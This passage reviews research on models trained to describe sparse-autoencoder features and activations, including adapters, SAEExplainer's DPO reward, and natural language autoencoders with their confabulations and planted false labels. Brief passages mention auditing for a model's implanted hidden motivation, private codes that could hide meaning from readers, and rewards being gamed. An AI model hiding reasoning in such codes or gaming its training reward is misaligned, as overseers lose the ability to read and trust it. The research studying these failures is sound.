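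The evidence from studies of behaviour is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict its behaviour better than explanations by other models do, even when those models are stronger. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour, and found that neither had an advantage in predicting itself. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites experiments in which models sometimes detected a concept that researchers had inserted into their activations. It also cites one in which models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than that of other models. It concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks, but neither universal nor reliable.

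### A frozen model with a small adapter

Pepper and colleagues found the largest reported lead of a student over its labels. They gave the target model the same kind of word-definition prompt, but first passed the feature's direction h through their adapter:

f(h) = αh + b

The target model stays frozen, and training adjusts only the scale α and the bias vector b. A larger version adds a low-rank term, which can treat a limited number of directions differently from the rest.

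The researchers tested these adapters on new features with generation scoring. They also used detection for two of the four SAEs. Goodfire, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope are published collections of SAEs.

| Target model and SAE | Score | Labels | Labels with paraphrases | Scale and bias | With low-rank term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, Goodfire | Generation | 50.0% | 60.4% | 66.8% | 69.7% |
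| Llama-3.1-8B, Goodfire | Generation | 50.8% | 56.1% | 59.2% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | Generation | 36.6% | 41.1% | 46.1% | 44.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope | Generation | 32.6% | 39.1% | 38.9% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Goodfire | Detection (F1) | 0.673 | 0.701 | 0.760 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | Detection (F1) | 0.722 | 0.712 | 0.706 | 0.722 |

The student scores higher than the plain labels on generation in every row, though the margin is almost zero for Gemma with the low-rank term. On detection, it scores clearly higher than the plain labels at 70 billion parameters and ties with them at 8 billion. For Gemma, it does no better than paraphrased labels, even on generation.

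These scores depend on a best-of-six procedure. The size of the inserted vector strongly affects the description, and no single size suits every feature. Pepper and colleagues therefore generate six descriptions per feature, one at each of six sizes, and keep the one that scores best. They then score it again on fresh texts, since the highest of six noisy scores is usually too high. They enter each plain label as six identical copies, so selection cannot improve it. In the paraphrase condition, the six candidates are the original label and five rewordings by a language model.

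### Latent 41101

Pepper and colleagues illustrate the student's advantage with feature 41101 (they call features "latents") in a Goodfire SAE, which was not in the training data. Its label is "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which 50 other features share. When a model wrote short conversations to fit this label, the feature was active in only 2% of them.

Without training, the target model's answers changed erratically with the size of the inserted vector. It described a small hill at one size, a device that reports events at another and a formal meeting at a third. The best of these descriptions scored 17%. With the trained adapter, it wrote "Event listener and callback function definitions in code" at the first size and close variants at the other two. These descriptions scored between 98% and 100%. An event listener is code that runs a function when something happens, such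 as a mouse click.

The researchers acknowledge that they picked this example for effect. In the Goodfire SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, 30 of the 4,541 features tested (0.7%) were never activated by any version of the label in ten attempts, but were activated every time by one of the student's descriptions. In Llama Scope, the same was true of 87 of 3,243 features (2.7%). Such cases therefore account for only a small part of the student's lead. To estimate their net benefit, one would also have to subtract the features for which the label was good and the student's description was useless.

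### When a closer fit to the labels is worse

A full-rank adapter replaces the scale α with a matrix that can transform each direction differently. For Llama-3.1-8B, it has 16.8 million trainable parameters instead of 4,097. Trained on Llama Scope labels, this adapter reached a loss of 0.64 on its training labels but 1.74 on labels for new features. The scale-and-bias adapter had a loss of 1.79 on new features and almost the same on its training data. Adding a low-rank term to the scale-and-bias adapter lowered its loss on new features to 1.62.

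Pepper and colleagues suspect that the full-rank adapter works like a lookup table. SAE directions are spread across nearly all of the 4,096 dimensions, so a full matrix has room to memorize labels for individual directions. Among adapters trained on activations for Wikipedia topics, which vary mostly within about 200 dimensions, the full-rank adapter generalized better than the smaller ones. The number of labels per vector does not explain the difference, because the full-rank adapter overfitted even with six labels per SAE feature and did not overfit with only one per topic.

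The loss on new features measures fidelity, and the results for Gemma show how far this can diverge from accuracy:

| Adapter for Gemma-2-9B | Loss on labels of new features | Generation score |
|---|---|---|
| Scale and bias | 2.01 | 38.9% |
| With low-rank term | 1.88 | 32.8% |
| Full-rank | 1.99 | 37.0% |

The adapter that predicted the labels best wrote descriptions with the lowest generation score, almost the same as the labels' own score (32.6%), and the adapter that predicted them worst had the highest score. For Llama-3.1-8B, the low-rank term also improved the fit to Llama Scope labels and slightly lowered the generation score, but it raised the detection score. Choosing an adapter by its agreement with held-out labels could therefore mean choosing one that writes worse descriptions.

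### Is it averaging?

Pepper and colleagues attribute the student's lead to its averaging over thousands of noisy labels. Consistent with this, performance rose with the number of labels, though the gains shrank beyond 20,000 to 30,000.

One of the paper's results suggests that averaging isn't the whole explanation. A scale-and-bias adapter trained only on Wikipedia topics scored 39.3% on generation for Llama Scope features, compared with 36.6% for the labels. It wasn't trained on SAE labels, so it could not have averaged out their errors. However, it scored only 0.519 on detection, compared with 0.722 for the labels, so training on SAE labels seems to matter a great deal for detection.

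The learned bias vector supports the same conclusion. It accounts for about 85% of the improvement in loss, but it is identical for every feature and so cannot contain anything specific to latent 41101. With only the bias inserted, the adapter trained on Goodfire labels produced "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives", a typical Goodfire label that describes nothing in particular. The bias mostly conveys what kind of answer to give, so the specific content has to come from the feature's direction and from what the frozen model does with it.

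Another adapter was trained on labels written in capital letters. Its descriptions were in capitals when the inserted vector was small and in normal case when it was large. With the best-of-six procedure, the descriptions scored 60.7%, almost the same as the 61.8% for a normally trained adapter. The adapter had copied a systematic pattern in its training labels, but the content of its descriptions was little worse.

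### Selection, writing skill and the choice of score

Much of the lead comes from choosing among candidates. On 1,000 new features, the adapter trained on capitals scored at most 42.8% when the researchers used one size for all features, but 60.7% when they kept the best of six candidates. The original labels score 50.8% on this SAE without selection, so with only one attempt this student would probably have scored lower. At 70 billion parameters, the student's lead on generation shrinks from 19.7 points to 9.3 when the labels come with paraphrases.

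Paraphrases still leave the teacher at a disadvantage, because they repeat one guess in different words, while the student's six descriptions can differ in meaning. A fairer comparison would use six labels written independently from different excerpts. Selection also uses the target model's activations, which are new evidence that neither the labels nor the adapter's training contained. Selection slows the student as well, because someone has to generate and run test texts for each candidate.

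*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) improves feature descriptions through such testing without any student. The system proposes several descriptions of a feature, writes texts to test them, measures the activations and revises the descriptions. GPT-5 wrote both these descriptions and the Neuronpedia-style labels used for comparison. Averaged over twelve combinations of model and layer, the generation score rose from 0.30 with the labels to 0.59 with SAGE's descriptions, while a score for predicting activity on existing texts rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The evaluation covered only ten features per combination, but the results resemble those of Pepper and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, with a large gain on generation and a small one or none on recognizing active texts.

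The student may simply write better than the model that wrote the labels. This is most plausible for the 70-billion-parameter student, but the untrained version of the same model scored only 48.1% on generation and 0.538 on detection with the same six attempts. Li and colleagues' results are also evidence against this explanation, since their 70-billion-parameter student described the small Llama's features worse than the small Llama did. In Pepper and colleagues' comparisons, the model that wrote the student's descriptions also wrote the test texts for generation and judged the texts for detection. That model may interpret its own phrasing more accurately than the labels' phrasing, and this advantage is harder to rule out.

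The detection result at 70 billion parameters is the strongest evidence that a student can be more accurate than its labels. The student leads by 0.059 on texts that came from neither the student nor the source of the labels, even when the labels come with paraphrases. However, the result covers only one SAE at one layer, and the student still had more varied candidates to choose from.

The student's wins on generation and detection also come from different descriptions, because the researchers picked the best candidate separately for each score. For one feature of the 70-billion-parameter model, "Technical explanations of how software systems work" scored 0.80 on detection and 0% on generation. The best candidate on generation, a fragment about embedded and operating systems, scored 100% on generation and 0 on detection. This is among the most extreme cases, but in general descriptions of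 broad categories did better on detection, while descriptions of specific concepts within them did better on generation. A user who needs one description per feature would lose some of the reported performance on at least one score.

Neither score would readily show that a label naming a topic is too broad, which is the problem Karne found. If a description does not mention a language, a model asked to write a matching conversation will usually write it in English. The description could then get a perfect generation score even if the feature responds to the topic in English but not in Serbian. This could happen whether the description came from the teacher or from a student that had copied the teacher's mistake.

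## Training that adds a reward from the target model

Pepper and colleagues used the target model's activations after training to choose among descriptions. Other methods use the activations during training. They begin with a *warm start*, a first stage of ordinary imitation, and then reward the student for descriptions that pass a test on the target model. The teacher supplies no labels for this later stage, so repeating one of the teacher's mistakes can lower the student's reward.

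### Turning activations into preferences

SAEExplainer (He et al.) trains a student model to describe SAE features. The student is the instruction-tuned version of the target model, and during the warm start it learns to imitate the default Neuronpedia labels, which GPT-4o-mini wrote. For layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the warm start used 10,000 labelled features, and the reward stage used another 5,000 features without labels.

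For each of these 5,000 features, the student writes six descriptions. A language model then writes four short texts to fit each description, and the researchers run the target model on them. The score is the feature's highest activation in any of the description's four texts.

Suppose the six descriptions of a feature score 40, 38, 30, 12, 0 and 0. The one with 40 becomes the preferred description. The rejected one is the best description that scores at least 15% less, here the one with 30. Pairing the preferred description with a slightly worse one teaches the student finer distinctions than pairing it with one that scores 0. The procedure skips a feature if even its best description scores below a threshold, or if all six score about the same.

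The student learns from these pairs through *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes preferred texts more likely relative to rejected ones. If y⁺ is the preferred description and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺) ) − log( p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻) ) ] )

Here p is the student's current probability of writing a description, p₀ is its probability before this round of training, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At the start both ratios are 1, and the loss is log 2 (about 0.69). With β = 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.49 once the student is ten times as likely as before to write the preferred description and a tenth as likely as before to write the rejected one. A larger β makes the loss level off sooner, which keeps the student closer to its starting point.

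After one round, the improved student writes new descriptions, and the researchers score them in the same way and run a second round of DPO. Once trained, the student writes a description without any testing, so comparing candidates adds computation only during training.

### Most of the gain came after imitation

He et al. tested the method on two layers in each of three models, with 300 new features per layer. Their main measure, generative accuracy, is a strict form of generation scoring. It uses ten sentences per description and counts a sentence only if the feature's activation exceeds half its highest recorded value.

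The *input score* is the share of features that respond more strongly to texts written to fit the description than to unrelated texts. For the *output score*, the researchers amplify the feature while the target model writes. A judge then uses the description to pick the resulting texts out of three sets, so guessing scores 33.3. These are the results for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B:

| Descriptions | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score |
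|---|---|---|---|
| Default labels (used for training) | 21.0 | 62.7 | 62.7 |
| Labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 71.3 | 63.3 |
| Labels by GPT-5 | 38.9 | 77.0 | 63.3 |
| Student | 46.1 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

The student beat its own training labels on all three measures in all six layers, and it had the highest generative accuracy on every layer. Its lead over GPT-5 on the input score in the table is only one feature out of 300. On layer 31 of the same model, GPT-5's and Claude's labels both had a higher input score than the student's (86.3 against 84.3). On layer 22 of Gemma-2-27B, GPT-5's labels had a higher output score (40.0 against 38.3), though neither score is far above guessing.

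He and colleagues tested the student after each training stage on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. The first round of DPO raised generative accuracy by 26 points, the input score by 20.3 and the output score by 5. The second round raised all three further. The finished student had an input score of 68.0, so before DPO, when it had trained only by imitation, it must have scored below 48, slightly worse than its labels at 49.0. On this measure, the student's lead over its labels came from the reward rather than from averaging over noisy labels.

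For example, after imitation, the student described one feature in that layer as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the ten test sentences activated the feature. After both rounds of DPO, the description specified the building, commissioning and cancellation of ships, particularly in the Royal Navy, and all ten activated it.

### A reward that resembles the test

The test of generative accuracy is similar to the reward the student was trained on. In both, a language model writes texts of 15 to 30 words to fit a description, and the score depends on how strongly the feature responds to them. The reward takes the best of four texts, while the test counts successes among ten, and He and colleagues used different instructions for the two. Even so, the student may have learned which wordings make a language model write activating texts. GPT-5 and Claude were not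 trained on this reward, so the student's lead on this measure probably overstates how much more accurate its descriptions are.

The reward also favours narrow descriptions, because it never tests texts that activate the feature but do not fit the description. The student described one Llama feature as film titles that include the word "Hates". A text with three such titles raised the feature's activation to 12.44, more than four times the highest recorded value. He et al. treat this as confirmation of the description, but a text that repeats one word can produce an extreme value without showing where the feature is usually active.

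Another of their experiments points to the same problem. When they raised the number of candidates per feature from two to six to ten, generative accuracy rose each time and the output score fell. They conclude that maximizing activation makes a description lose some of its broader meaning.

The student still does better than its labels on measures less closely related to the reward. One is the output score, which depends on how the feature affects the model's writing, something the reward does not measure. On layer 15 of Llama, the student's output score was 6.7 points higher than that of its labels (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 12.7).

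He and colleagues also asked three people to decide from a description which of two similar texts activates a feature. With the student's descriptions, they chose correctly for 43.7 of 50 features on average, compared with 40.7 for Claude's labels, 37.3 for GPT's and 31.0 for the default labels. Random guessing would average 25. This is better evidence of a gain in accuracy than the headline figure, because no language model had to write texts from the descriptions or judge them.

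The student's descriptions were also easier to tell apart. He and colleagues looked at the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar directions and counted how many had descriptions among the most similar 10%. The share was 15.9% for the default labels and 3.7% for the student's descriptions. On small SAEs, better descriptions are the main benefit, since the student saves little work. For example, training used 15,000 of the 16,384 features in the SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

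### Rebuilding an activation from its description

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduces the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which describes a whole activation instead of a single feature. An NLA consists of two models that start as copies of the target model. The *activation verbalizer* receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor*, which has only the layers up to the one under study, predicts the original activation from these paragraphs.

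If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstructor's output, the two models minimize

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs h̄ has an FVE of 0, and a perfect one has an FVE of 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

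The warm start relies on guesses because nobody knows the correct description of an activation. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a text and lists the four or five features likely to be most important to a language model for predicting the next word. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation at the text's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. Claude never receives the activation, so its list may not match what the activation represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

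The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions keep the format of Claude's lists throughout. Without a warm start, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that only the warm start and a penalty for drifting from it keep the text in fluent English.

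### More information, but not fewer false claims

The descriptions do become more informative during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three open models and had a separate language model answer questions about a text from the description alone. It also answered the same questions from the description of a similar text with a different answer. After the warm start, the correct answer was typically 1.8 to 3 times as likely with the right description as with the wrong description. After a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, this factor rose to between 3.3 and 11. Most of the increase came from the wrong descriptions becoming more misleading, but the right ones also became more useful.

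The information can be useful for auditing models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), automated auditors uncovered a model's implanted hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3% without one.

However, better reconstruction does not always make a description more useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether descriptions mention a plausible method for a maths problem that the target model has just solved, and whether they reveal the period in which a text was written. Both scores improved early in training and later declined, while reconstruction kept improving.

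NLAs also *confabulate*, or invent details. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a rabbit, one description quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which weren't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model split such descriptions into individual claims and check each one against the text.

The NLA's claims about the theme of a text were right more often than its claims about specific details such as quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text's subject. For example, the NLA described a text about Korean historical records as naming the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text did not mention by that name. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

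The researchers then deleted individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim hurt it more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim hurt it more than deleting an unrelated one. The reward should therefore somewhat encourage the verbalizer to make true claims. But the pattern was noisy in individual cases, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training.

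When Lek and colleagues repeated the procedure on their three models, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as FVE rose. In the four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models, between 76% and 93% of checkable claims had no support in the text. A claim counted as supported only if the text stated or implied it, so these figures include plausible guesses. The two studies used different target models and judges, which may explain why one found a flat rate and the other an increase.

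*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured how well the reconstructor of one released NLA separates true descriptions from false ones by comparing the activation rebuilt from each description with the real one. The correct description gave a closer match than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It gave a closer match than fluent versions of itself with one false claim only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance.

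One possible explanation is that the verbalizer and the reconstructor had developed a private code in which words lost their usual meaning. Denamganaï found little sign of this, because the reconstruction hardly changed when an unrelated model reworded the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got similar results from paraphrases and French translations. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that such codes consistently developed in artificial tasks where the truth was known, so readable text does not rule them out.

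### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to reconstruction, which doesn't measure all the information in a description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that narrows this to "left or right" is informative, but the two remaining directions average to zero, as did the original four. The best single guess is therefore no better than before, and the description earns no extra reward.

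Their alternative, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor use the description to remove noise from a noisy copy of the activation. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the description reduces the error by ruling out "up". The reward sums the errors over many noise levels. In the table, both NLAs for each model come from Lek and colleagues' own training runs. The classification score measures how well a reader can infer properties of the text from the description.

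| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard reward | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification, standard reward | Classification, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The descriptions remain about as useful for classification, although scores for predicting the target model's behaviour fell slightly on two of the three models. Most claims are still unsupported. With Flow-NLA, the share of unsupported claims stayed near or below its level after the warm start, so the new reward mainly avoids the increase that the standard reward causes. Neither reward checks claims against the text, and Lek and colleagues caution that the new one may still reward unsupported wording.

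Bazzani and Mossing reward true claims directly. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the text and four possible continuations, then gives each description a score s from 1 to 9 for the accuracy of its claims. The verbalizer's reward becomes

r = −‖h − R(z)‖² + β (s − 5)/4

The added term lies between −β and +β, and the researchers chose β so that the term accounted for about half of the variation in reward. They used the term only for the last 50 of 550 training steps. Adding it made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. The one clear drawback was that the descriptions less often reflected concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations.

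An earlier attempt penalized false claims throughout training, and the verbalizer learned to be vague. Given a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting", which is less likely to be wrong but also less informative. The later scoring instructions give almost no credit for vague statements, and the shorter training phase made the descriptions only slightly vaguer.

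*Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes another way such a reward can fail. When it rewarded the verbalizer for claims the text supported, the score rose because different sentences counted toward it, not because the text supported more of the claims. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) instead uses repeated rounds of DPO, as in SAEExplainer, to reduce invented details in descriptions of activations. Denamganaï proposes adding a training term that compares a true description with false ones, but has not yet tested it.

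### Which mistakes each reward penalizes

In the earlier example, the "rather than" feature had a label about technical terms. Under SAEExplainer's reward, a language model would write texts about algorithms to fit this label. The feature would stay inactive unless a text happened to contain a phrase of contrast, so a candidate such as "expressions of contrast" would probably score higher. This would be true even if Neuronpedia mislabelled every contrast feature in the same way, because the score comes from the target model. Unlike averaging over labels, the reward can therefore correct systematic errors.

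But the student must generate the better description itself. If all six candidates repeat the teacher's mistake and none activates the feature, the procedure drops the feature. So a good warm start matters even for correcting the teacher's mistakes. With 15,000 features in total, He and colleagues got better results from using 10,000 for imitation and 5,000 shared by both rounds of DPO than from using 5,000 for each of the three stages.

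This reward also does not correct mistakes that leave the activation just as high. The overly broad topic labels that Karne found can earn the full reward, as they can in generation scoring. Labels that omit a feature's effect on the output can also earn it.

In an NLA, a false statement can receive as much reward as a true one. Suppose the verbalizer mentions King Jungjong when, and only when, a text is about Korea's Joseon dynasty. The reconstructor then learns to map the name to the average activation for those texts. The name helps reconstruction as much as the phrase "a text about the Joseon dynasty" would, even if the king never appears in the text. If the verbalizer wrote about ancient Rome instead, the reconstructor would produce the wrong activation and the reward would fall. This would explain why the themes in NLA descriptions are more reliable than the details.

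It also means that reconstruction alone does little to remove false statements learned in the warm start. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that after a deliberately implausible warm start, an NLA had nearly normal reconstruction even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A reward for factual accuracy helps with claims that a judge can check against the text. The judge cannot check a claim that the target model suspects it is being tested, and Bazzani and Mossing instruct the judge to neither reward nor penalize such claims.

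## Experiments that falsify the teacher's labels on purpose

Researchers must establish that a teacher was wrong before they can show that a student inherited one of its natural mistakes. Li and colleagues had to sort 100 disagreements by hand. Planting errors avoids this problem because the researchers already know what is wrong with the labels. They can search the student's output for the planted errors and train a second student on the original labels for comparison. Burns and colleagues planted errors in ordinary classification data by flipping correct labels at random. In explanations, researchers have planted irrelevant sentences, false statements, capital letters and text from another case.

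### Carthage in every label

Michael Zhang and Alex Turner ran the most detailed of these experiments for *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (2026). They changed only the guesses that Claude supplies for the warm start of a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Their target model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and they used Anthropic's published code with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000.

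In the first experiment, every label ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", a phrase associated with the Roman senator Cato. After the imitation stage, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence to its descriptions. It could only have come from the labels, since Qwen is very unlikely to hold this opinion. The sentence disappeared completely within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of that stage.

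Zhang and Turner attribute this to the limit of 150 tokens per description. The sentence is the same for every activation, so it gives the reconstructor no information and takes up space that other words could use. The penalty for drifting from the warm start favours keeping the sentence, so the benefit of dropping it must have outweighed that penalty.

In the second experiment, Claude wrote a love of Carthage into the labels and tried to make it hard to remove. One label described "List-completion momentum, like Carthage's legendary merchant networks". After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, 9% of the descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end of training, after 780 steps, 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it, both without praise, and one of those referred to Carthage College. Zhang and Turner suspect that the metaphors disappeared because the same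 information fits into fewer words without them.

### Labels written to be false

In the third experiment, Claude identified the important features of a text and then wrote something related to them but false. One text advertised an Amsterdam workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, and Claude wrote in its label that the craft originated in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Claude did not manage to make everything false. It almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly.

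Zhang and Turner call a claim plausible if it is true of the text, since nobody knows whether it is also true of Qwen's computation. Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and scored each claim's plausibility from 0 to 1. The table compares the run on false labels with a control run on ordinary labels. FVE, the fraction of variance explained, measures how good the reconstruction is.

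| Measure | Ordinary labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer's loss after imitation | 1.39 | 1.43 |
| FVE from Claude's labels, after imitation | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE from the verbalizer's descriptions, after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after imitation | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The verbalizer learned to write false labels almost as well as ordinary ones, which surprised the researchers. The reconstructor did worse with false labels, but reinforcement learning closed nearly all of that gap while barely making the claims more plausible. In the control run, reinforcement learning made the claims less plausible, consistent with the rise in unsupported claims that Lek and colleagues found. The control still ended with about eleven times as many plausible claims as the false-label run, so the quality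 of the warm start still mattered after reinforcement learning.

The two verbalizers can produce fairly similar descriptions. One test text recommends a manual resistance exercise after a set on a squat machine and breaks off at "exer". The control run's verbalizer described it as rehabilitation marketing, with an invented focus on elderly and disabled people. The other verbalizer described a book about exercise. Both correctly reported that the text ended in "exer".

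Reinforcement learning also had few true claims to reinforce. If a description contains about five claims and 0.08% of claims are plausible, only one description in 250 contains a plausible claim. As with SAEExplainer, training can reward a true description only if the student writes one.

### Why false descriptions can still work

One of Zhang and Turner's two explanations is that a few true details are enough, especially the correctly quoted final words. *some observations about nla explanations* supports this with evidence from Anthropic's released NLA for Gemma 3 12B. Its descriptions nearly always have three parts, the last of which is about the final token. Deleting the first two parts increased reconstruction error only a little, while deleting the last increased it much more.

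Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of each label. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps, close to the control's 0.70. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because reinforcement learning can put any useful information into that paragraph. Quite different warm starts also end up near the same FVE. In a quick follow-up run, the warm start trained the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. The verbalizer did this badly and began reinforcement learning with an FVE of 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a new control, but both finished at about 0.67. Deleting parts of finished descriptions is therefore a better way to find out which words the reconstructor relies on, since we can't infer that from a final FVE of this size.

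The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn, as it could with the name of a king who never appears in the text. A short calculation shows why the reward does not penalize this. For squared error, the best reconstruction from a description z is the average activation among cases with that description, E[h | z]. Suppose a code g replaces each description with a different false one and never gives two descriptions the same replacement. Then

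E[ h | g(z) ] = E[ h | z ]

and the lowest possible reconstruction error is the same for the false descriptions as for the originals.

Zhang and Turner compare this to subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated numbers. The comparison is loose because the reconstructor trains directly on pairs of descriptions and activations. It can therefore learn a private code without sharing its teacher's starting weights. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* found that descriptions passed the reconstruction test through their general gist as well as through private codes.

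Denamganaï planted fluent false claims in finished descriptions and also tried mechanical word swaps. When both changed the same amount of wording, the reconstructor was slightly better at rejecting the swaps, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. A reconstructor may therefore be better at detecting damaged text than well-written falsehoods.

### How far the result might carry

Zhang and Turner caution that they studied one small and fairly old model with a reduced dataset. But the smaller dataset does not seem to explain the low plausibility in their control run. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of claims from Anthropic's released NLA for the same model lacked support in the text. The remaining 7.4% is nearly the same as the control's 7.6%, even though the two groups used different judges and scoring rules.

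Larger models may behave differently. Zhang and Turner note that Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had an FVE of 0.61, lower than theirs, but that 64% of its claims about a text's theme and 24% of its claims about details were plausible. A more capable verbalizer might write true claims more often even after a false warm start, which would give reinforcement learning more true claims to reinforce. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment at that scale.

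The judge is another language model, and Claude also wrote the labels. Errors by the judge could hardly explain the difference between 21% and 0.08%. The rise from 0.08% to 0.7% is less certain, because at five claims per description it amounts to about 30 more plausible claims out of 5,000, and the rate did not rise steadily during training.

### Labels in capital letters

The adapter that Pepper and colleagues trained on capitalized labels had no later reward that could remove the capitals. Its results on 1,000 new features show how strongly both the capitals and the generation score depended on the size of the inserted vector:

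| Size of inserted vector | Descriptions in capitals | Generation score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 12.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

Only the adapter's bias can carry a pattern that is the same for every feature. When the inserted vector is small, the bias dominates and the capitals appear. For latent 41101, the feature for event listeners in code, the smallest vector produced "THE ASSISTANT IS EXPLAINING HOW TO USE A NEW CONCEPT OR FEATURE", which has the right form but no specific content. The two middle sizes produced "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING", and the largest produced a normal-case remark about prepositions.

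The adapter therefore never unlearned the capitals, and a strong input only suppressed them. In the best-of-six procedure, the chosen description was in capitals 58.2% of the time. Restricting the choice to descriptions in capitals lowered the score from 60.7% to 51.1%.

Capital letters do not make a label wrong, so this experiment provides little evidence about errors in what labels say. The result also depends on the adapter's limited capacity. Pepper and colleagues point out that an adapter with one scale and one bias cannot learn patterns that depend on the input. If the labels called all contrast features "technical terms" but described other features correctly, this adapter would have no direct way to store that rule, whereas a fine-tuned language model could store it directly.

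### Labels that belong to another case

Researchers can also leave the labels unchanged but assign them to the wrong cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this only to choose how strongly to scale an activation before inserting it into the verbalizer. They trained one verbalizer on correct labels and another on randomly assigned ones. The second can learn how labels are usually worded but nothing about a particular activation, so the difference in loss indicates how much the first learns from the activation. The same control would help interpret Zhang and Turner's losses of 1.39 and 1.43, which may be close because most of the loss comes from wording that any label could contain.

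Experiments with reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, show how thoroughly models imitate mismatched text. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained models to solve mazes using search traces randomly swapped between mazes, and none of the traces the trained models wrote were valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes a similar test with school mathematics. Models trained on swapped traces still solved 82% of problems like those in training but never wrote a valid trace. Randomly shuffling a tenth of the words in part of each training trace barely lowered accuracy, and again the models wrote no valid traces.

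*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) trained small models on correct answers paired with incorrect traces. The models often answered well even though their traces were poor, but in one additional comparison the incorrect traces also lowered answer accuracy. These models were solving problems, not explaining another network. Still, as in the experiment with false NLA labels, good performance on the measured outcome did not mean that the accompanying text was correct.

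*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) plants the false facts in the target model instead. The researchers trained a Llama model on shuffled facts about people, then had a trained verbalizer read each person's attributes from the model's activations. If the verbalizer had relied on the activations, its answers should have matched the shuffled facts, but for a person's country they matched the original facts in 94% of cases. The match was weaker for other attributes, from 3% for favourite drink to 49% for favourite kind of music. The verbalizer probably guessed the country from associations it had already learned, for instance with names. A false description can therefore come from the student's prior associations as well as from its teacher's labels.

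### What the training objective penalizes

The experiments with the Carthage sentence, the false statements, the capitals and the mismatched traces all trained the student by imitation, which penalizes any departure from the labels.

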